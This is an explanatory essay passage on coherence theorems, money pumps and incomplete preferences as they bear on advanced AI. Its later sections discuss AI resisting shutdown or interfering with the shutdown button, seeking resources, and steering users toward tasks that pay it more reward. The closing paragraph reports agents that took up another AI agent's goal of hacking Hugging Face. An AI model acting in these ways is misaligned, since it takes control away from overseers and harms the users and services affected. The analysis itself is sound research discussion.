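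The dispute over whether there are any "coherence theorems" is mainly about such gaps. In the 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley found no proof that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The closest result is the complete class theorem, which goes back to Abraham Wald. Roughly, it shows that a policy for responding to observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of nonzero probabilities. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

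Rohin Shah agreed with Thornley about what the theorems say, but thought it harmless to leave such conditions out of an informal summary. He also proved a small theorem showing that an agent must avoid circular preferences if no one can pump it for money. His agent has a price for every possible swap, so its preferences are already complete. Thornley replied that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument about AI is meant to establish. He seems right, because a theorem that assumes complete preferences can't show that an AI will have them.

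Yudkowsky replied that he could exploit the gaps directly. Since an agent with a gap won't object to a swap in either direction, he would choose whichever direction helped to complete a money pump. Suppose an AI has the egg and a dollar. Yudkowsky offers it the album in exchange for both, and it accepts because it has no preference. He then offers it the egg without the dollar in exchange for the album, and it accepts again, which leaves it a dollar poorer than when it started.

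But the AI's preferences never forced it to accept either swap. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg and a dollar for the album, the AI would refuse to trade the album for the plain egg. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between the two. This policy assumes that the AI knows which offers are coming and can predict its own choices, but an agent without this knowledge can lose money even if its preferences are complete.

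Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a formal rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it and discards any that are worse than another. It then chooses any remaining plan that wasn't already worse than some acceptable plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never carries out a plan when a better one was available. The result holds for agents that keep to their original plan and for agents that reason backwards from their later choices. It also holds for agents that choose a new plan at every step, provided the probabilities of events don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

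If rationality doesn't require completeness, some of the other axioms lose support too. The most thorough money pump arguments are in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, and his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. The case against strictly circular preferences doesn't depend on that assumption, because the pizza buyer preferred one option to the other at every step.

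### Why a gap is not a conflict

If an agent's preferences have a gap, we can add the missing comparison without changing any preference it already has. In the example, the album could rank above both versions of the egg, below both, or between them. The pizza buyer, however, has to give up one of his preferences to get a consistent ranking.

Petersen uses a precise version of this distinction, due to Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura. If an agent likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next, and the chain leads back to where it started, none of its steps may be a strict preference. Preferences that meet this condition can be incomplete and even intransitive. Preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking if and only if they meet this condition.

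The detective who suspended judgement was in a similar position. His range of credences left many bets undecided, but a coherent person could hold any single credence in the range. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* represents an agent with gaps in its preferences by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a utility function. Such an agent prefers one option to another only if every pair in the set gives the first option higher expected utility.

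Gaps in an AI's preferences cause odd results when there is risk. Suppose an AI has two utility functions and prefers one option to another only when both rank it higher. The egg has utility 3 by the first function and 0 by the second, the album has 0 and 3, and a watch has 1 and 1. A coin toss between the egg and the album has an expected utility of 1.5 by both functions, so the AI prefers the toss to the watch. But whichever prize it wins, it won't prefer that prize to the watch.

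*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this problem is general. If an agent's preferences have gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, the independence axiom is incompatible with the plausible principle that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper treats this as a reason to look for a theory without independence.

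Another puzzle involves two closed boxes. A coin toss decided which one holds the egg and which the album, and somebody added a dollar to the left box. The left box offers the same chance of each item as the right box, plus a dollar, so it seems clearly better. But if the AI could see inside, it would have no preference between the boxes, however the coin had landed. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that a rational agent must still prefer the left box. Neither puzzle gives anyone a way to take the AI's money, but they leave it unclear which theory would describe an AI with gaps in its preferences.

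### Whether the gaps would last

An AI that always followed Petersen's rule might gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences until it behaved like an ordinary maximiser. Petersen argues that this can't happen if the AI knows what choices it may face. He compares the AI to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

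Surprises can settle some choices that the AI's preferences leave open. Suppose the AI gives up the egg with a dollar for the album, and only then learns that it can swap the album for a plain egg. The rule now makes it keep the album, so it behaves as if it preferred albums to plain eggs. But if the AI can compare options only within separate groups, its choice among the best options from different groups always stays open.

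John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, objects that the AI's behaviour is what matters. He argues that once it has settled on a plan, it will act as though it had complete preferences that favoured that plan. Thornley hopes to use gaps in preferences to build AI that has no preference about when people shut it down, so that it won't spend resources on preventing or causing a shutdown. Wentworth's concern is that the gap would be useless for this if the AI chose at the start a plan in which nobody pressed the shutdown button, and then protected that plan.

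Petersen answers that an AI with gaps in its preferences might choose differently if it were offered the same options again, which an AI with a strict preference wouldn't do. He agrees that his rule alone wouldn't make an AI accept shutdown, and says that Thornley's proposal adds further requirements for that. His theorems are a reply to the claim that gaps make an AI exploitable, but they don't show that an AI with gaps would be safe.

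Critics also argue that for any capable AI with gaps in its preferences, one could probably build an equally capable AI without them, and that the second would often be simpler. That may be true, and it bears on which systems people will build, but it is a claim about engineering and doesn't depend on whether gaps make an AI exploitable.

### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble

The case for Bales's second premise is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI capable. Engineers improve the systems, companies keep the best ones, and AI increasingly helps with the work. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this effort should also make it less exploitable.

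Bales replies that some institutions under heavy competitive pressure have circular preferences anyway. Suppose a company's board has three members, who rank three plans like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. A consultant could in principle charge the board for each change of plan and bring it back to the plan it started with. Democracies can also have cyclic preferences, when one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X. Companies still decide by majority vote, and many democracies thrive.

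Bales doesn't claim that these examples prove much. Directors also remember what they have already paid for and would probably refuse to vote on the same plans a fourth time. The examples suggest that an agent can have circular preferences without losing much, perhaps because its habits protect it, and an AI might have similar habits.

Greater intelligence may also make coherence harder. Psychologists have found that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that people draw finer distinctions. An agent that cares about more features of its options has more preferences to keep consistent and will find it harder to notice when they conflict.

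How much an AI would gain from coherence depends on who might exploit its conflicting preferences. An exploiter would have to know those preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have something to trade. If an AI has circular preferences about rare minerals, people who own none can't exploit those preferences. Coherence also doesn't protect against the most common ways of taking advantage of others, such as lies, threats and better information. For example, a perfectly coherent investor can still lose everything to someone who understands the stock market better.

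The risk may be greater for an AI than for a person, though. Bales mentions that an adversary might get hold of an AI's code. An adversary with a copy of the system could also test thousands of trades on it before approaching the original. And events can lead an agent around its cycle of preferences even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

Bales weighs these benefits against the effort of making the AI coherent, which developers could instead put into making it better at something else, such as finance. Exact coherence is also computationally infeasible for an agent with a detailed picture of the world, as it was for the mathematician. His most original point is about an AI that designs other AI.

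### A successor with consistent preferences

Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay up to 5 to swap any of these options for the one it prefers. It is now building a successor that it wants to be consistent. It has to leave out at least one of these preferences, so it designs the successor to rank A first, B second and C third.

The successor has C and pays 3 to exchange it for A. But its maker prefers C to A and would have paid 5 to have C instead, so by the maker's preferences the total loss is 8. Any other consistent ranking would lead to a similar loss in some other trade, because it would reverse at least one of the maker's preferences. The maker therefore has a reason not to make its successor consistent. Bales assumes here that the maker cares about the outcomes themselves, whichever system brings them about.

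The maker also has to consider what would happen to an exact copy of itself. Suppose the copy starts with C, and a trader offers it B, then A, then C again, for 3 each time. The copy ends up with C and 9 less. The consistent successor would buy B and then A, refuse to go back to C, and end up with A and 6 less. The maker still prefers the copy's result, because it thinks C is worth up to 5 more than A and the copy has spent only 3 more.

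After a second round the copy has spent 18, and the maker prefers the consistent successor's result. So the maker's decision depends on what it expects its successor to face. A consistent successor that ranks A above C is a bad idea if it will mostly face single choices between A and C, but worth building if it will meet patient traders.

The maker could also build a successor that preferred A to B and B to C but had no preference between A and C. Its preferences would satisfy Bossert and Suzumura's condition. If it also kept what it had whenever it lacked a preference, it would turn down the offer of A for 3. But it could still get A by paying for B first, so leaving out the preference would only reduce the maker's problem.

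Bales's argument counts against the idea that an incoherent AI would automatically want to repair itself. It gives weaker support to the idea that the incoherence would last, because others may also influence the AI's preferences.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace thinks AI faces real pressure to become more coherent, and that this pressure can act in three ways. The AI may have reasons to reform its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it may have reasons to make it more coherent, and coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. The successor case is a problem only for the first way. A company that sells an AI doesn't share the AI's preference for C over A, so it loses nothing by training that preference away.

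Like the gym assistant, an AI can be under this pressure even if some utility function fits everything it does. Grace compares this to a couple sitting in a parked car because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. They look like a couple enjoying a chat, but they will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Grace also expects an incoherent AI to become coherent by settling on preferences close to those it already has. An AI that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is unlikely to come to value some exact sequence of red and blue balls, though that would also be coherent. With a settled figure, it would waste fewer balls and so get more of what it wanted. A company that changed its strategy with each of three rotating chief executives would likewise achieve more if it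 kept to one strategy. Grace therefore thinks that pressure towards coherence is also pressure towards pursuing goals effectively, which could be dangerous if the goals are bad.

She is much less sure how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which she mainly wrote, lists conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the conflict, risk losing enough to make the problem a priority, treat that risk as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. An agent might fail the third condition by spreading its indifference, as her apple trader did, or in the way Bales's successor case describes.

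Humans have had a long time to become coherent, and they still choose inconsistently in Allais's lotteries. Grace takes this as some evidence that the pressure to become coherent is weak. But engineers have built machines that quickly acquired abilities humans took hundreds of thousands of years to develop.

Training can push an AI towards consistent preferences even if the AI never notices that its preferences conflict. *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky's example of an AI that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Training that rewards the AI for having apples will discourage this. Yudkowsky thinks many local corrections of this kind add up to "an imperfect bounded shadow" of expected utility maximisation. But they would do so only in situations that training tests, because training would not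 correct a conflict that never reduces the AI's reward.

Competition is a harsher test of coherence. *Agency and Coherence* describes a hypothetical population of simple creatures with random reflexes that change their surroundings. Some creatures turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Others keep moving towards situations that help them reproduce, so they become more common. Once there are enough of these coherent creatures, they begin to seek out and exploit the incoherent ones. Developers usually train each AI model separately, so it doesn't face this exploitation by other agents during training.

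One reader pointed out that the coherent creatures win only if coherence takes few resources. Suppose a coherent agent needs one unit of time for each step, while a rival needs 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move in 1% of its steps. The rival has about a 50.5% chance of taking 68 steps without a mistake, so it will win most races of that length or shorter. In longer races, the coherent agent has the advantage.

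Competition can protect incoherent agents. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites work by the economists David Laibson and Leeat Yariv on how competitive markets do this. If one trader charges an AI 3 for each swap, a rival can take the business by charging 2, and others can undercut the rival. The AI may still repeat the same cycle of swaps, but it will lose much less each time.

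Levine (2026) makes a cautious case for coherence in *Math for AI Safety*. Competition may select for agents that behave like maximisers, and reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. But Levine considers the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

On this evidence, advanced AI should be most coherent where conflicts between its preferences are frequent, damaging and easy to detect, as they would be for an AI that trades shares all day. There is much less reason to expect coherence in choices it rarely faces. Bales accepts a weaker premise, that exploitation pushes AI towards expected utility maximisation but not necessarily close to it.

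### How to model such an AI

Even an exact maximiser would be hard to predict if we didn't know its utility function, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Shah's example of the twitching robot shows. Bales concludes that the third premise fails too, unless we can say something about which utilities and probabilities an AI is likely to have.

Suppose an AI gets a utility of 1 for every game of chess it wins, wherever and whenever it plays. More computing power would let it win more games, and so would staying switched on. We can therefore expect it to seek resources and resist being shut down. This prediction depends on the goal being open-ended. An AI that wanted to win one game by Friday would have much less reason to seek resources or resist shutdown.

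Bales suggests that researchers might learn which utility functions are plausible by studying current training methods. They might also expect simple functions, since those are easier to compute with. If so, researchers would narrow down their predictions mostly through these considerations, before applying expected utility theory.

A local model may be more accurate for an AI that is only partly coherent. It would treat the AI as an expected utility maximiser only in situations like those in its training, or only in its dealings with people. Such an AI could seem perfectly coherent to every person who traded with it and still lose money to a cleverer AI.

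Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should aim for local coherence. An assistant could have complete preferences within each task but gaps between tasks. It would then do its best at whichever task the user chose, without trying to influence the choice. If it instead had a separate reward for each task and maximised the total, and it usually earned 1 for a spreadsheet and 0.3 for a legal memo, it would have a reason to persuade its user to ask for spreadsheets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to build an assistant with these gaps on a large scale.

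A model with several parts is better suited to conflicts that persist. The board's majority votes form a circle, but anyone who knew the members' three consistent rankings could predict those votes. If the board acted only when all three members agreed, it would have no preferences among X, Y and Z. An AI made of several parts could therefore have circular preferences or a gap in its preferences, depending on how the parts reach a decision. The gap might not last, because the parts could make deals. Wentworth worries that the parts of an AI designed to accept shutdown would do this, and that some of the deals would involve interfering with the shutdown button.

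Another approach is to study a system's goals directly. Mazeika and colleagues did this by fitting utilities to language models' answers. Researchers can also change an agent's situation and observe where its choices switch. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, when a hidden fact about the patient determines which will work. Suppose the first can work only if the patient has a certain gene and the second only if not, and the agent switches to the first when the probability of the gene reaches 0.4. If it cares only about curing the patient, it must think that

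0.4 × (success rate of the first) = 0.6 × (success rate of the second),

so it considers the first treatment 1.5 times as effective where it can work. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt have proved a general theorem of this kind. If an agent does nearly as well as possible however researchers alter its environment, they can recover an approximate model of that environment from its choices.

The theorem requires the researchers to know the agent's utility function. Without further assumptions, they can't work out both its goals and its beliefs from its behaviour, because many combinations of the two fit the same choices. They also can't assume that its goal is the reward from its training. Levine notes that trained systems often don't adopt the reward as their goal, especially in situations unlike those in training.

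Some goals don't come from training. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Levine, another AI agent had given them this goal, and investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning to find out what had happened. Someone who modelled these agents as maximisers of their training reward would probably have missed this goal.
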